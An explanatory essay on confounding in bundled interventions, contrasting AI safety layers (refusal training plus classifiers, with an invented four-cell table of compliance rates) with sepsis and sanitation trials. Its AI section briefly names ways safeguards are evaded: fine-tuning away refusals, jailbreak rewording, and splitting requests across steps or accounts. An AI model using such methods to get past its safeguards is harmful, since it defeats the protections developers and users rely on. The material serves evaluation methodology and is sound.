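# Confounding when AI safety mitigations are tested in bundles

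## What a comparison of bundled mitigations measures

In AI safety, a mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, whether developers train it into the model or add it around the model. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seldom rely on a single mitigation, and they often test several together. Testers compare a version of the system that has all the mitigations with one that has none, counting the harmful requests each version answers. The difference between the two counts measures the combined effect of the mitigations. It does not show how much each one contributed, so quoting it as evidence for a particular mitigation is misleading. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test several treatments at once.

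The vocabulary comes mostly from clinical trials. An arm is one of the conditions that a trial or evaluation compares. A component is a single mitigation whose own effect is in question, and a bundle is several components that experimenters introduce together in the same arm. The estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate, including whatever the experimenters hold fixed. A study of a bundle usually has a sound estimand, but it often differs from the quantity that a reader wants, or that a developer needs when deciding which safeguards to keep.

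### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models, describes the usual methods. Developers collect examples of good behaviour, such as refusals to explain bomb-making, and train the model to imitate them. They also have people compare alternative answers, then use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push the model towards the answers people prefer. In newer variants, a second AI system compares the answers using a written set of principles.

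A classifier is a separate detector that flags or blocks harmful inputs, outputs or internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Some classifiers are ordinary language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. Others are models trained for the job, or probes, which are very small detectors that work on the activations and need little compute. When a classifier flags something, the system may withhold the answer, end the session or pass the exchange to a human reviewer.

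Developers layer refusal training and a classifier because each has known weaknesses, and the second layer may catch what the first lets through. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo refusal training, and attackers can get past it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that reword a request or bury it in a different context. Attackers can also evade a classifier that is only a prompted language model by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

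Both kinds of layer can also produce over-refusal, which is declining or blocking harmless requests, and classifiers add computation and delay. Developers therefore have an engineering reason to ask what each layer contributes, apart from any scientific one. The Forum describes members testing controls singly, which helps to locate the weak component, and also in combination, which can expose vulnerabilities that don't appear when each part is tested alone.

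### How arms come to differ

A co-intervention is anything other than the tested component that experimenters do differently in the two arms. In a test of a classifier, for example, refusal training is a co-intervention if only the arm with the classifier has it. Reviewers of medical trials routinely check for co-interventions. *The Joanna Briggs Institute Critical Appraisal Checklist for randomized controlled trials* includes an item on whether the researchers treated the groups identically apart from the intervention of interest.

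*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to uplift trials, which are randomised studies of how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. It advises researchers to keep conditions identical except for AI access, and warns against bundling the AI with a better interface or extra training. In its example of "construct confounding", the treatment group gets an AI system plus dedicated training, so any gain could come from the AI, the training or the two in combination.

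An arm can acquire something extra by quite different routes, and the remedy depends on the route.

In the plain sense, a bundle is a set of mitigations that experimenters deliberately test together. They may write "refusal training plus classifier" into the protocol and assign the whole package to one arm at the start, so anyone who reads the protocol can see the bundle.

The extra measure can also be added after assignment. This is close to what clinicians usually mean by *cointervention*, which HTA Glossary defines as additional diagnostic or therapeutic procedures that members of the experimental group, the control group or both receive during a randomised trial. These extras bias the comparison only if the groups receive them unequally. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane reviews of medical evidence,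 gives the example of staff monitoring patients on a new treatment more often than patients on standard care, which raises the risk of bias. The chapter makes an exception for monitoring that was an intended part of the new treatment, so whether closer monitoring counts as a bias or as part of the treatment depends only on the trial's protocol. An AI evaluation can be biased in the same way when engineers patch the safeguarded system each time a tester breaks it but leave the comparison system unchanged.

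Confounding in the classical sense is different. Higgins and colleagues say it occurs when group assignment and outcome have common causes. Suppose a company switches its classifier on only for accounts that look suspicious. Those accounts also send more dangerous requests, so harmful answers could well be more frequent where the classifier is on, even if the classifier works.

Randomisation solves this last problem but not the other two. If a coin toss for each account determines whether the classifier is on, suspicion no longer influences assignment, and on average the two arms contain the same mix of accounts, even in respects nobody has thought to measure. But if every account gets either both refusal training and the classifier or neither, the data can't show how much each component contributes. Going from a thousand accounts to a million only narrows the margin of error around their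 combined effect. Randomisation doesn't prevent creep either, since the extra measures are added after the toss and often because of it. To limit creep, trialists use strict protocols and blinding, which means keeping participants and staff unaware of who is in which arm. Blinding is sometimes impossible, as when a trial compares surgery with a drug, and it is probably difficult in AI tests, where a tester can often see that a separate filter has cut an answer off. To separate the effects in a deliberate bundle, a trial can add an arm that gets only one of the components.

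For bundled mitigations, a broader definition of "confounding" is more useful than the classical one. A component's effect is confounded when it is mixed with the effect of something else that differs between the arms, however that difference arose.

### Four cells behind one number

Let p(r,c) be the rate of harmful compliance, meaning the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a system answers harmfully after all its layers have acted. Here r is 1 if the model has had refusal training and 0 if not, and c is 1 if a classifier is running and 0 if not. When the requests are adversarial attempts, AI security researchers usually report p as the attack success rate.

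Now suppose that testers send the same 1,000 harmful requests to four versions of one system. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Invented rates of harmful compliance | No classifier (c = 0) | Classifier (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **No refusal training (r = 0)** | 100% | 5% |
| **Refusal training (r = 1)** | 10% | 4% |

A bundled comparison uses two of these cells, p(0,0) = 100% and p(1,1) = 4%, and gives a difference of 96 percentage points. The other two cells show the effect of each component. The classifier lowers p by 95 points on a model that never refuses (100% to 5%), but by only 6 points on a model that already has refusal training (10% to 4%). Refusal training lowers p by 90 points by itself (100% to 10%) and by 1 point when the classifier is already in place (5% to 4%).

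The 96-point drop doesn't determine any of those four numbers. If the two corner cells stayed the same, but the classifier alone had left compliance at 100% and refusal training alone had lowered it to 4%, the bundle would still have removed 96 points with a useless classifier. If those two figures were swapped, refusal training would be the useless part. Each might also do nothing without the other, for example if the training makes the model phrase dangerous answers in a way the classifier can recognise. A two-arm test would give the same result in all three cases, at any sample size.

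With the full table, the bundled effect breaks up exactly:

p(0,0) − p(1,1) = [p(0,0) − p(0,1)] + [p(0,0) − p(1,0)] − [p(1,1) − p(1,0) − p(0,1) + p(0,0)]

96 = 95 + 90 − 89

The first bracket on the right is the classifier's effect alone, and the next is refusal training's effect alone. The final bracket is the interaction, the amount by which one component's effect depends on whether the other is present. It equals 95 − 6, and also 90 − 1, so it is the same whichever component one starts from. Here the interaction reflects overlap between the components. Of the 1,000 requests, the classifier alone stops 950, refusal training alone stops 900, and the bundle stops 960. If each layer in the bundle stops exactly what it would have stopped alone, there are 890 requests that each layer would have stopped on its own, and adding the separate effects counts them twice. Real layers may not behave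 this way, because refusal training changes the text that an output classifier reads, but the identity is arithmetic and holds either way.

The sign of an interaction depends on whether the figure counts harm or harm prevented, so anyone who reports one has to state which. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), an introduction for epidemiologists, uses the same final bracket as its measure of interaction on the additive scale. A positive value there means that two factors together raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Its main example is smoking and asbestos, which both cause harm. Mitigations reduce harm, so a value of +89, counted in harmful answers, means that the two protections together reduce harmful answers by 89 points less than the sum of their separate effects.

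One could also split the 96 points by the order in which the components are added. Adding refusal training first gives it 90 points and the classifier 6, while adding the classifier first gives it 95 and refusal training 1. Both splits are correct, so a company could truthfully credit its classifier with either 95 points or 6. Averaging over the two orders gives the classifier 50.5 points and refusal training 45.5, which are their Shapley values, from a game theory rule for sharing out a joint gain. These shares add up to 96, but they are a bookkeeping convention, and neither is the effect of switching on a component in any of the four systems in the table.

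### The add-on comparison and its background

An add-on comparison measures a component's own effect directly. Its two arms differ only in that component, so no other difference can confound the result. Testing the refusing model with and without the classifier compares 10% with 4%, a difference of 6 points. The same test on the model without refusal training gives a difference of 95 points, which is equally free of confounding.

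The two answers differ because the rest of the system differs. An add-on comparison holds it fixed at some setting, and that setting is part of the estimand. "The classifier removes 6 points" is short for "the classifier removes 6 points from this model, with this refusal training, on these requests". If the developer later weakens the refusal training to reduce over-refusal, the 6-point figure no longer applies, and the old test provides no information about the new figure.

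Suppose the classifier is placed in front of a mix of systems, a fraction q of which have refusal training, and that whether a system has this training is unrelated to which requests it receives. From the figures in the table, the classifier's average effect is then 95 − 89q points. This is 6 points when every system has refusal training, and removing the training from a tenth of the systems raises it to about 15.

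The same formula roughly describes what happens under attack. A jailbreak that completely defeats refusal training moves the system from the r = 1 row of the table to the r = 0 row, and the classifier's contribution rises from 6 points to 95. Much of the case for layering depends on this increase. A developer who looked only at the 6 points might drop the classifier as a marginal extra and discover its value only when a jailbreak succeeded. The argument assumes that the jailbreak doesn't weaken the classifier. Some attacks presumably weaken both layers, in which case neither row applies and the testers need new measurements for that attack.

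A researcher without access to all four versions might add the same classifier to different models, some that refuse a lot and some that refuse little. This tests for effect modification rather than interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines interaction as the joint causal effect of two exposures, and effect modification as a difference in the effect of one exposure across levels of some other variable. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) distinguishes them by whether the interest is in intervening on one factor or on both. Models that refuse a lot also differ from the others in size, age and training data. If the classifier adds less to them, that is useful to know, but it doesn't show that refusal training is the reason. Showing that requires setting r deliberately and leaving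 the rest of the model unchanged.

Testing every combination of the components is a factorial design, which for two components means filling all four cells. AI developers can feasibly do this. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that a developer might give safety researchers a version of a model with reduced refusal training, which would at least approximate the r = 0 row. One difficulty is sample size, since estimating an interaction precisely takes far more data than estimating a single effect of the same size.

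### When unequal arms still give a valid answer

A comparison of unequal arms can be the right study if it estimates the quantity that the decision depends on. The clearest case is when that quantity is the effect of the whole bundle. A company deciding whether to release a system with both safeguards, or a regulator asking how much safer the release is than the bare model, needs p(0,0) − p(1,1) and not the separate effect of each safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who estimate residual risk by modelling how far the whole mitigation system reduces risk compared with an unmitigated baseline. In medicine, too, the right quantity depends on the decision. Higgins and colleagues note that the effect of assigning people to an intervention suits a health policy question, while the effect of adhering to it suits a patient's own choice. An AI developer could likewise estimate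 the effect of a classifier as deployed, including timeouts and outages, or of a classifier that runs every time.

Unequal arms are also not a problem if the investigators already know that the extra component has no effect on the outcome. If the safeguarded arm differs from the other by a classifier and a new colour scheme, few people would object to crediting the classifier with any difference in results. But the investigators need to know this about the particular outcome they are measuring, because a component can change one outcome without changing another. Higgins and colleagues give the example of patients who know which treatment they are getting, which may change how often they visit a clinic without having any important impact on mortality. The extra component must also not change how the outcome is recorded. In another of their examples, a drug causes headaches, the headaches lead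 to more brain scans, and the scans find more symptomless tumours in the treated group, although the drug causes no tumours. An extra logging tool in one arm of an AI test could similarly help graders notice harmful answers that they would have missed in the other arm.

Refusal training plainly fails this condition, and the size of the resulting error in the invented table depends on which effect the reader wants to estimate. The bundled figure of 96 is one point too high as an estimate of what the classifier does alone (95), but 90 points too high as an estimate of what the classifier adds to a refusing model (6). In general, the first error equals what refusal training adds when the classifier is already in place, and the second equals what refusal training does alone. A bundled result can therefore be very close to one of the component effects, but someone who has only the two corner cells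 can't tell that it is.

The remaining option is to take the effect of one mitigation from other data. If those data show that refusal training alone removes 90 points, subtracting that from the bundle's 96 gives the classifier's effect on a model that already has refusal training (96 − 90 = 6). To find the classifier's effect on its own, the investigators also need the size of the interaction, here 89 points (96 − 90 + 89 = 95).

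However, the borrowed figure of 90 must come from the same model, or one that behaves the same, and from similar requests and grading. Suppose the outside study used somewhat easier prompts, and refusal training removes only 85 points on the prompts at hand. The correct subtraction would then give 96 − 85 = 11, almost twice the 6 that the investigators report. The 5-point error is small relative to 90 but almost as large as the reported 6. Subtraction therefore seems least reliable for measuring a small addition to a system that already works well, which is where developers would most like to use it.

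### Differences and ratios

The comparisons so far have used differences in percentage points. Researchers often report ratios instead, and the choice can change whether an interaction exists. The *Terms used in therapeutics* glossary defines the two standard clinical measures. Absolute risk reduction is the difference between the event rates in the two groups, and relative risk reduction is that difference divided by the control group's rate. Here are both measures for the invented table.

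| Comparison (invented figures) | Harmful compliance | Points removed | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle against nothing | 100% → 4% | 96 | 96% |
| Classifier alone | 100% → 5% | 95 | 95% |
| Classifier on a refusing model | 10% → 4% | 6 | 60% |
| Refusal training alone | 100% → 10% | 90 | 90% |
| Refusal training behind a classifier | 5% → 4% | 1 | 20% |

If a classifier lowers a refusing model's rate of harmful answers from 10% to 4% of harmful requests, the same effect can be reported as a 60% cut or a 6-point reduction. It can also be reported as the number needed to treat, which the glossary defines as one divided by the absolute reduction, rounded up. Here that number is 17, meaning the classifier has to screen 17 harmful requests, on average, to prevent one harmful answer.

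On the ratio scale, no interaction means that the separate ratios multiply. Refusal training alone leaves 0.10 of the baseline rate and the classifier alone leaves 0.05, so together they would leave 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The table shows 4%, eight times as much. If that cell were 0.5%, the classifier would let through one harmful answer in twenty with or without refusal training (100 down to 5, or 10 down to 0.5), and there would be no interaction on the ratio scale. There would still be an overlap of 85.5 percentage points, because the classifier would remove 95 points without refusal training and 9.5 with it.

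Mitigations this strong must overlap in points. Separate effects of 95 and 90 points could add up only if p(1,1) were −85%, and the share of requests answered can't be negative. Even a bundle that stopped every request would show an overlap of 85 points, so the floor at zero accounts for most of the 89 in the invented table. A large overlap in points therefore doesn't by itself show that the layers are badly designed.

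Whether two factors interact, and in which direction, can depend on whether their effects are measured as differences or ratios. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives an example in which the risk is 2% with neither factor, 5% and 7% with one or the other, and 10% with both. The differences add up (3 + 5 = 8), so there is no interaction in percentage points, but the joint risk ratio is 0.57 times the product of the separate ones. The tutorial also uses lung cancer data from an earlier study, in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos and 4.5% for those with both. In these data the interaction is positive in differences and negative in ratios. If both factors affect the outcome, an interaction absent on one of these scales must be present on the other. A claim that two mitigations do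 or do not interact therefore means little unless the scale is stated.

The tutorial argues for using differences when deciding where to spend a limited resource, because differences give the number of events. In its example, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but a hundred doses cure three extra people there and five in the second. The same reasoning applies to a developer with only enough computing power to run a classifier on part of its traffic. Ratios are useful mainly as a benchmark for whether two layers fail independently. If the layers in the invented bundle failed independently, it would let through 0.5% of requests. It lets through 4%, which means that the layers miss many of the same prompts.

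Even that comparison does not establish the cause. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* cautions that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism, and the same caution applies to mitigations. An eightfold excess could arise because some prompts are hard for any detector, or because refusal training changes the wording of the remaining harmful answers so that the classifier no longer recognises them. STROBE favours presenting separate and joint effects side by side, and Knol and VanderWeele complain that authors often omit what readers need to judge interaction on both scales. For two mitigations, reporting all four rates with their denominators would supply this information and takes little extra work once the tests are done.

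## Bundled treatments in medicine: sepsis care and household sanitation

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, blood pressure falls so low that organs run short of oxygen. In 2001, doctors at one American hospital reported that a six-hour bundle of treatments, early goal-directed therapy (EGDT), cut hospital deaths from severe sepsis and septic shock by about a third. Three much larger trials later found no benefit. Because EGDT is a bundle, researchers still disagree about what the original result meant.

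### The original sepsis trial

In *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock*, Rivers, Nguyen and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 263 emergency patients to early goal-directed therapy (EGDT) or standard therapy. In the EGDT group, 30.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with 46.5% in the standard therapy group.

The review *Advanced Hemodynamic Management in Patients with Septic Shock* lists the targets in EGDT, each of which has its own treatment. Doctors give fluids until the pressure in a large vein near the heart reaches 8 to 12 mmHg, and they use drugs to keep the mean arterial pressure between 65 and 90 mmHg. A catheter in the vein also measures central venous oxygen saturation (ScvO2), which drops when the circulation delivers too little oxygen for the body's needs. If ScvO2 is below 70%, doctors transfuse red blood cells until these make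 up at least 30% of the blood's volume. If ScvO2 stays below 70%, they add dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, according to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018).

Patients in the standard arm also received organised care. According to *A survey of Canadian intensivists' resuscitation practices in early septic shock*, doctors in both arms followed algorithms with goals for venous pressure, arterial pressure and urine output. The EGDT arm had one further goal, the ScvO2 target. More than 94% of patients in each arm promptly received adequate antibiotics, so antibiotics can't explain the difference in deaths.

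On paper, the trial added little more than a single target to the comparison treatment, but pursuing that target led doctors to give more dobutamine, more red cells and large amounts of fluid. Any of these might have saved lives. Closer attention at the bedside might have too, since Rivers and colleagues blinded only the clinicians who took over after the first six hours. According to the Canadian survey, it is unclear which aspect of the package influenced survival most.

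### Three larger trials

American and European intensive care societies recommended EGDT in guidelines from 2004 onwards. In *A Randomized Trial of Protocol-Based Care for Early Septic Shock*, the ProCESS Investigators (2014) tested it again in 31 American emergency departments and added a third arm that followed a simpler protocol. The details of the three arms, shown here beside those of the 2001 trial, come from *Management of septic shock* (Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015).

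| Trial and arm | Care during the first six hours | Patients | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivers, EGDT** | Goals for venous pressure, arterial pressure, urine output and ScvO2 | 130 | 30.5% |
| **Rivers, standard** | The same goals without ScvO2 | 133 | 46.5% |
| **ProCESS, EGDT** | A protocol that copied the Rivers bundle | 439 | 21.0% |
| **ProCESS, simpler protocol** | Fluids adjusted to blood pressure and heart rate; no compulsory central catheter; transfusion only for severe anaemia | 446 | 18.2% |
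| **ProCESS, usual care** | Whatever the treating doctor chose | 456 | 18.9% |

The ProCESS figures count deaths in hospital within 60 days. The differences between its arms were well within the range of chance.

Two other trials, ARISE and ProMISe, compared EGDT with usual care alone, and neither found a benefit. ARISE studied 1,591 patients at 51 centres in Australia and New Zealand. ProMISe, which Mouncey (2015) describes as a pragmatic trial, took place in England. The review *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* gives a total of 4,183 patients for all three trials, which leaves about 1,250 for ProMISe.

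The investigators had planned from the start to pool their data, so they harmonised their entry criteria, protocols and outcomes. *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* (Rowan, Angus and colleagues, 2017) reports the pooled analysis, known as PRISM. The analysis covered 3,723 patients at 138 hospitals, according to NEJM Journal Watch. EGDT produced no better outcomes than usual care and cost more.

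The low death rate in the later trials does not by itself explain why they found no benefit from EGDT. In 2001 the death rate in the EGDT arm was about 0.66 times that in the standard arm. The same ratio in ProCESS would have lowered the death rate from 18.9% to about 12.4%, a drop of 6.5 points. Instead, the death rate was 2.1 points higher with EGDT than with usual care, and a rough calculation from the published rates gives a 95% confidence interval from 3 points lower to 7 points higher. That interval excludes a 6.5-point drop, so ProCESS conflicts with the 2001 result on the ratio scale as well as in percentage points.

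### Why the benefit disappeared

One explanation is that usual care had become more like EGDT. ProCESS staff identified patients quickly and gave them antibiotics and fluids before randomisation. Cabrera and Pinsky report that usual-care patients received an average of 2.1 litres of fluid before entering the trial and another 2.3 litres over the next six hours. That total of 4.4 litres is close to the 4.9 litres that EGDT patients received in 2001, although the periods aren't quite the same. More than half of the usual-care patients also had a central venous catheter, although nobody required it.

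If usual care already included early fluids and antibiotics, the later trials measured only what the rest of EGDT added to them. That is a different effect from the one measured in 2001, although both comparisons are called "EGDT against usual care", so both results could be correct. *Recognizing and managing sepsis*, the ProCESS investigators' own account, supports this explanation. It reports that the method of giving fluids and blood-pressure drugs made no difference as long as doctors gave them early and aggressively, alongside early antibiotics.

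Cabrera and Pinsky argue that the ProCESS trial substantiates prompt recognition, antibiotics and resuscitation as the cornerstones of treatment. There are good medical reasons to believe this, but the trial can't establish it, because every arm received all three. They also cite a fall in sepsis deaths over 12 years in which, they say, the only new treatment was protocolised care. This trend is weak evidence about any one component. Hospitals that search harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment has not improved.

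The patients may also have differed. *Early goal-directed therapy*, a commentary on the trials, raises concerns about comparing ProCESS and ARISE with the 2001 study, citing severity of illness, fluids before randomisation and overall mortality. The measures of severity are mixed. EGDT patients' average APACHE II score, which rises with the severity of illness, was 21.4 in 2001, 20.8 in ProCESS and 15.4 in ARISE. Blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, averaged 7.7 mmol per litre in 2001 and 4.8 in ProCESS.

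A difference in patients would also have changed the treatment. Doctors following EGDT transfuse only when a patient's ScvO2 stays low, so patients who arrive in better condition get less of the bundle. In the 2001 trial, 64.1% of EGDT patients received red cells, compared with 14.4% in ProCESS and 13.6% in ARISE. If transfusion accounted for the lives saved in 2001, the later trials hardly tested it, even though they used much the same protocol.

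Alternatively, the 2001 trial may have overestimated the benefit. It took place at one hospital, and by the same rough method, its 16-percentage-point difference in death rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 28 points. Small trials with striking results often exaggerate an effect. Any one of the later trials could also have missed a true benefit near the bottom of that range, because they were designed to detect reductions of 6 to 8 points. One reason for pooling them was to gain statistical power.

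The pooled analysis gives some evidence against the drift explanation. If EGDT failed because usual care had already adopted it, it should have helped more in hospitals whose usual care involved less fluid and fewer blood-pressure drugs, but it didn't. However, all the patients in the trials had early antibiotics and fluids, so even these hospitals may have been well ahead of ordinary practice in 2001. The analysis also found no benefit across a broad range of patients, which suggests that severity isn't the whole explanation.

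However, *The Effect of Early Goal-Directed Therapy On Outcome in Adult Severe Sepsis*, a meta-analysis of eight trials with 3,959 patients, found 13% fewer deaths with EGDT, in relative terms, among patients with APACHE II scores of 20 or more. It also found 22% fewer deaths when EGDT was compared with a protocol that had the same goals except the ScvO2 target, which would suggest that the target itself matters. But *Recognizing and managing sepsis* describes an earlier trial in which treatment guided by repeated lactate measurements did no worse than EGDT.

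ProCESS comes closest to isolating part of the bundle, because the simpler protocol also gave doctors rules for early fluids. Adding EGDT's catheter, ScvO2 target, transfusion rule and dobutamine brought no advantage (relative risk of death 1.15, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.51). As a set, these elements were therefore unnecessary for the patients and hospitals in the trial. One might still help while another does harm, and the two protocols also differed in how they guided fluids. NIHR Evidence's *An emergency department protocol to restore circulation doesn't improve outcomes* says that some aspects of EGDT are probably beneficial, but that it is unclear from current evidence which ones to choose.

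A direct test of the drift explanation would randomise patients between EGDT and usual care as it was in 2001, in a hospital that otherwise follows present standards. Such a trial would be very hard to justify, because patients in the comparison arm would have to go without care that doctors now regard as basic.

### Seven arms in rural Bangladesh

The WASH Benefits trial in Bangladesh was better designed to separate the effects of individual components. In *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea*, Luby, Rahman and colleagues (2018) enrolled 5,551 pregnant women in 720 clusters and randomised each cluster to one of seven arms. The women in a cluster lived close enough together for one health promoter to visit them on foot.

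The water arm received chlorine tablets and a storage vessel with a tap. The sanitation arm received improved latrines, potties and scoops for removing faeces. The handwashing arm received washing stations and detergent for making soapy water. In the nutrition arm, promoters gave feeding advice and supplied sachets of a fat-based supplement with vitamins and minerals. A fifth arm combined water, sanitation and handwashing, and a sixth combined all four components. Control households received nothing.

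The main outcomes were caregiver-reported diarrhoea in the past seven days and length for age after two years. Length for age is a Z score, the number of standard deviations by which a child is longer or shorter than the international standard for that age. Children in the control arm averaged −1.79.

| Arm | Women enrolled | Diarrhoea in past 7 days | Difference from control, in points (95% interval) | Length-for-age difference from control (95% interval) |
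|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 1,382 | 5.7% | – | – |
| **Water** | 698 | 4.9% | −0.6 (−1.9 to 0.6) | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) |
| **Sanitation** | 696 | 3.5% | −2.2 (−3.4 to −1.0) | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.09) |
| **Handwashing** | 688 | 3.5% | −2.3 (−3.4 to −1.1) | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.04) |
| **Water, sanitation and handwashing** | 702 | 3.9% | −1.7 (−2.9 to −0.6) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| **Nutrition** | 699 | 3.5% | −2.0 (−3.1 to −0.8) | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.36) |
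| **All four** | 686 | 3.5% | −2.2 (−3.3 to −1.0) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |

The differences in points allow for the matching of nearby clusters, so they don't always equal a simple subtraction of the percentages.

If Luby and colleagues had run only the control arm and the arm with all four components, they would have found less diarrhoea and slightly longer children. A health ministry could reasonably have paid for the whole package to improve growth. In the other arms, nutrition alone improved growth at least as much as the full package, while water, sanitation and handwashing did not improve it, either singly or together. Earlier observational studies had linked toilets to better growth, so readers of a two-arm trial might well have given sanitation some of the credit.

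A trial comparing only the combined water, sanitation and handwashing package with a control would have been misleading in a similar way. The package reduced diarrhoea by 1.7 percentage points, but sanitation alone and handwashing alone each did about as well. Adding the three separate effects predicts a reduction of 5.1 points from the control arm's 5.7%. Multiplying the separate prevalence ratios (0.89, 0.61 and 0.60) predicts a diarrhoea rate of about 1.9%, half the observed 3.9%. The components' effects overlapped whether they are added or multiplied, though the margins of error are wide.

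Households in the combined arms did not fall behind on the extra tasks. Soap was present at about 90% of handwashing places whether handwashing was promoted alone or as part of a package, and the other measures of adherence were similarly close. Because diarrhoea was unexpectedly rare, Luby and colleagues suggest instead that germs were spreading through only some of the usual routes. Shortly before, a study in nearby communities had found that the same water treatment cut reported diarrhoea by 36%, and 11% of that study's control group had diarrhoea. As with sepsis care, the benefit of a component may have depended on conditions that changed between trials.

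Comparing a single-component arm with the control arm also mixes the component's effect with that of promoter visits, because promoters visited every intervention household, at least weekly at first, but never visited the control households. Intervention families might also have underreported diarrhoea out of courtesy, which would produce similar reductions in many arms and could hide a real advantage of the combination. This is less likely because the water arm had visits too but no clear reduction in diarrhoea, and intervention families didn't report fewer bruises or scrapes, which none of the components should affect. Comparisons between two intervention arms avoid much of the problem, because both arms had visits.

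### The missing combinations

A full factorial trial of four components has 16 arms, one for each combination. WASH Benefits had seven: no intervention, each component alone, all four components together, and a package of water, sanitation and handwashing. It lacked all six pairs, such as sanitation with handwashing, and the three sets of three that include nutrition. The trial can therefore show that the package achieved less than the sum of its components' separate effects, but not which effects overlapped. At the planned size of 90 clusters per arm, 16 arms would have needed 1,440 clusters, twice the actual number.

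The trial contains a complete two-by-two factorial if the package of water, sanitation and handwashing counts as one component and nutrition as the other. The package reduced diarrhoea by 1.7 points and nutrition reduced it by 2.0, but together they reduced it by only 2.2, an overlap of 1.5 points. For growth, the separate gains of 0.02 and 0.25 add up to 0.27, but the combined gain was 0.13. That shortfall could easily be due to chance, and so could the direct difference between the four-component arm and nutrition alone, which was −0.12 with an interval from −0.26 to 0.01. The growth results don't support the hope that cleaner surroundings would make nutrition work better.

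### What a risk-of-bias assessment would flag

Cochrane reviewers assess such trials with a tool called RoB 2, which treats co-interventions as possible "deviations from intended interventions". Because the protocol defines the intended intervention, a trial of a deliberate bundle such as EGDT can easily pass this part of the assessment.

Under RoB 2, how reviewers judge a treatment given outside the protocol depends on which effect they want to estimate. For the effect of assigning people to an intervention, Higgins and colleagues count a deviation only if it is inconsistent with the protocol, arises because of the experiment and influences the outcome. Their example is a participant who feels unlucky to be in the comparison group and seeks the experimental treatment elsewhere. Treatments that doctors would have given anyway don't count, so the fluids that ProCESS patients received as part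 of ordinary emergency care would raise no concern, although they may explain the trial's result.

When reviewers assess the effect of adhering to an intervention, they can check whether important treatments outside the protocol were balanced between the groups, but this check is optional. Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance cribsheet* (2019) requires them to examine at least one type of deviation, and treatments outside the protocol are one of the options. *ROBINS-I V2*, the related tool for non-randomised studies, has dropped its question about co-interventions for this kind of effect.

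Higgins and colleagues recommend listing the likely extra treatments before the review begins. They also warn that a protocol may not define "usual care", so reviewers may have to document what counts as a departure from it. For sepsis, this would mean recording the fluids and antibiotics given in each comparison arm.

### The case for testing the package

Many trialists would answer that doctors need to know about the package as a whole. *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) makes the classic argument. It distinguishes explanatory trials, which test a hypothesis about how a treatment works, from pragmatic trials, which help doctors choose between treatments.

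*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, a history of the distinction between explanatory and pragmatic trials, retells an example from cancer treatment. Some patients receive radiotherapy alone, while others first have 30 days of chemotherapy to make the tumour more sensitive to it. An explanatory trial would test whether the chemotherapy has this effect by delaying radiotherapy until day 31 in both groups, so that only the chemotherapy differs. No doctor would impose that delay on a patient who was going to have radiotherapy alone. A pragmatic trial starts that group's radiotherapy at once, so the arms differ in both chemotherapy and timing. Its result applies to the choice patients actually face, between immediate radiotherapy and chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy.

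The same reasoning supports the two-arm trial of EGDT. A doctor treating a patient in shock must choose between the protocol and her own judgement. If the protocol saves lives, she should use it, even if nobody ever learns which part was responsible. Some components may also work only in combination. A measurement, for example, is useless without the treatment it triggers, so testing components one at a time could lead researchers to discard a package that works. Dividing a fixed number of patients among many arms also makes each comparison less precise, so a reliable answer takes longer, and with a disease this deadly, patients can die in the meantime.

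Schwartz and Lellouch extended the argument to trial statistics. If two treatments are equally good, a doctor does no harm by choosing either, so the only error a pragmatic trial must avoid is recommending the worse one. A trial designed to avoid only that error would need less than half as many patients, but trialists have not adopted the proposal.

Pragmatic trials are useful in medicine. The comparisons of EGDT with usual care showed that hospitals could stop requiring an expensive protocol, without anyone having to settle how it worked. When a bundle costs more than the alternative and works no better, the cheaper option should be chosen. A health ministry, unlike an individual doctor, can also often give part of a package to more people. Luby and colleagues argue that one cheap intervention with high uptake might prevent more diarrhoea across a large population than similar spending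 on a full package for fewer people. Their comparison of single and combined arms is therefore as practical as any test of the package.

The four-component package may still have reduced deaths, a benefit that looking only at diarrhoea and growth would miss. Children in that arm were 38% less likely to die than children in the control arm (2.9% against 4.7%). In the nutrition arm 3.8% died, which was not clearly different from control. Mortality wasn't a main outcome and the evidence is borderline (p = 0.037), so this is far from proof that the full package saves lives. But it is a reason not to discard the package just because its parts did as well on the two main outcomes.

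Glasziou (2023) suggests that one trial can sometimes serve both explanatory and pragmatic purposes. He thinks the aims are rarely incompatible and that a compromise is often possible, such as an explanatory sub-study inside a pragmatic trial. ProCESS did something similar by including a simpler protocol, which 446 patients received. Hospitals learned that they could leave out the compulsory catheter and the treatments tied to it, and the trial still compared EGDT with usual care.

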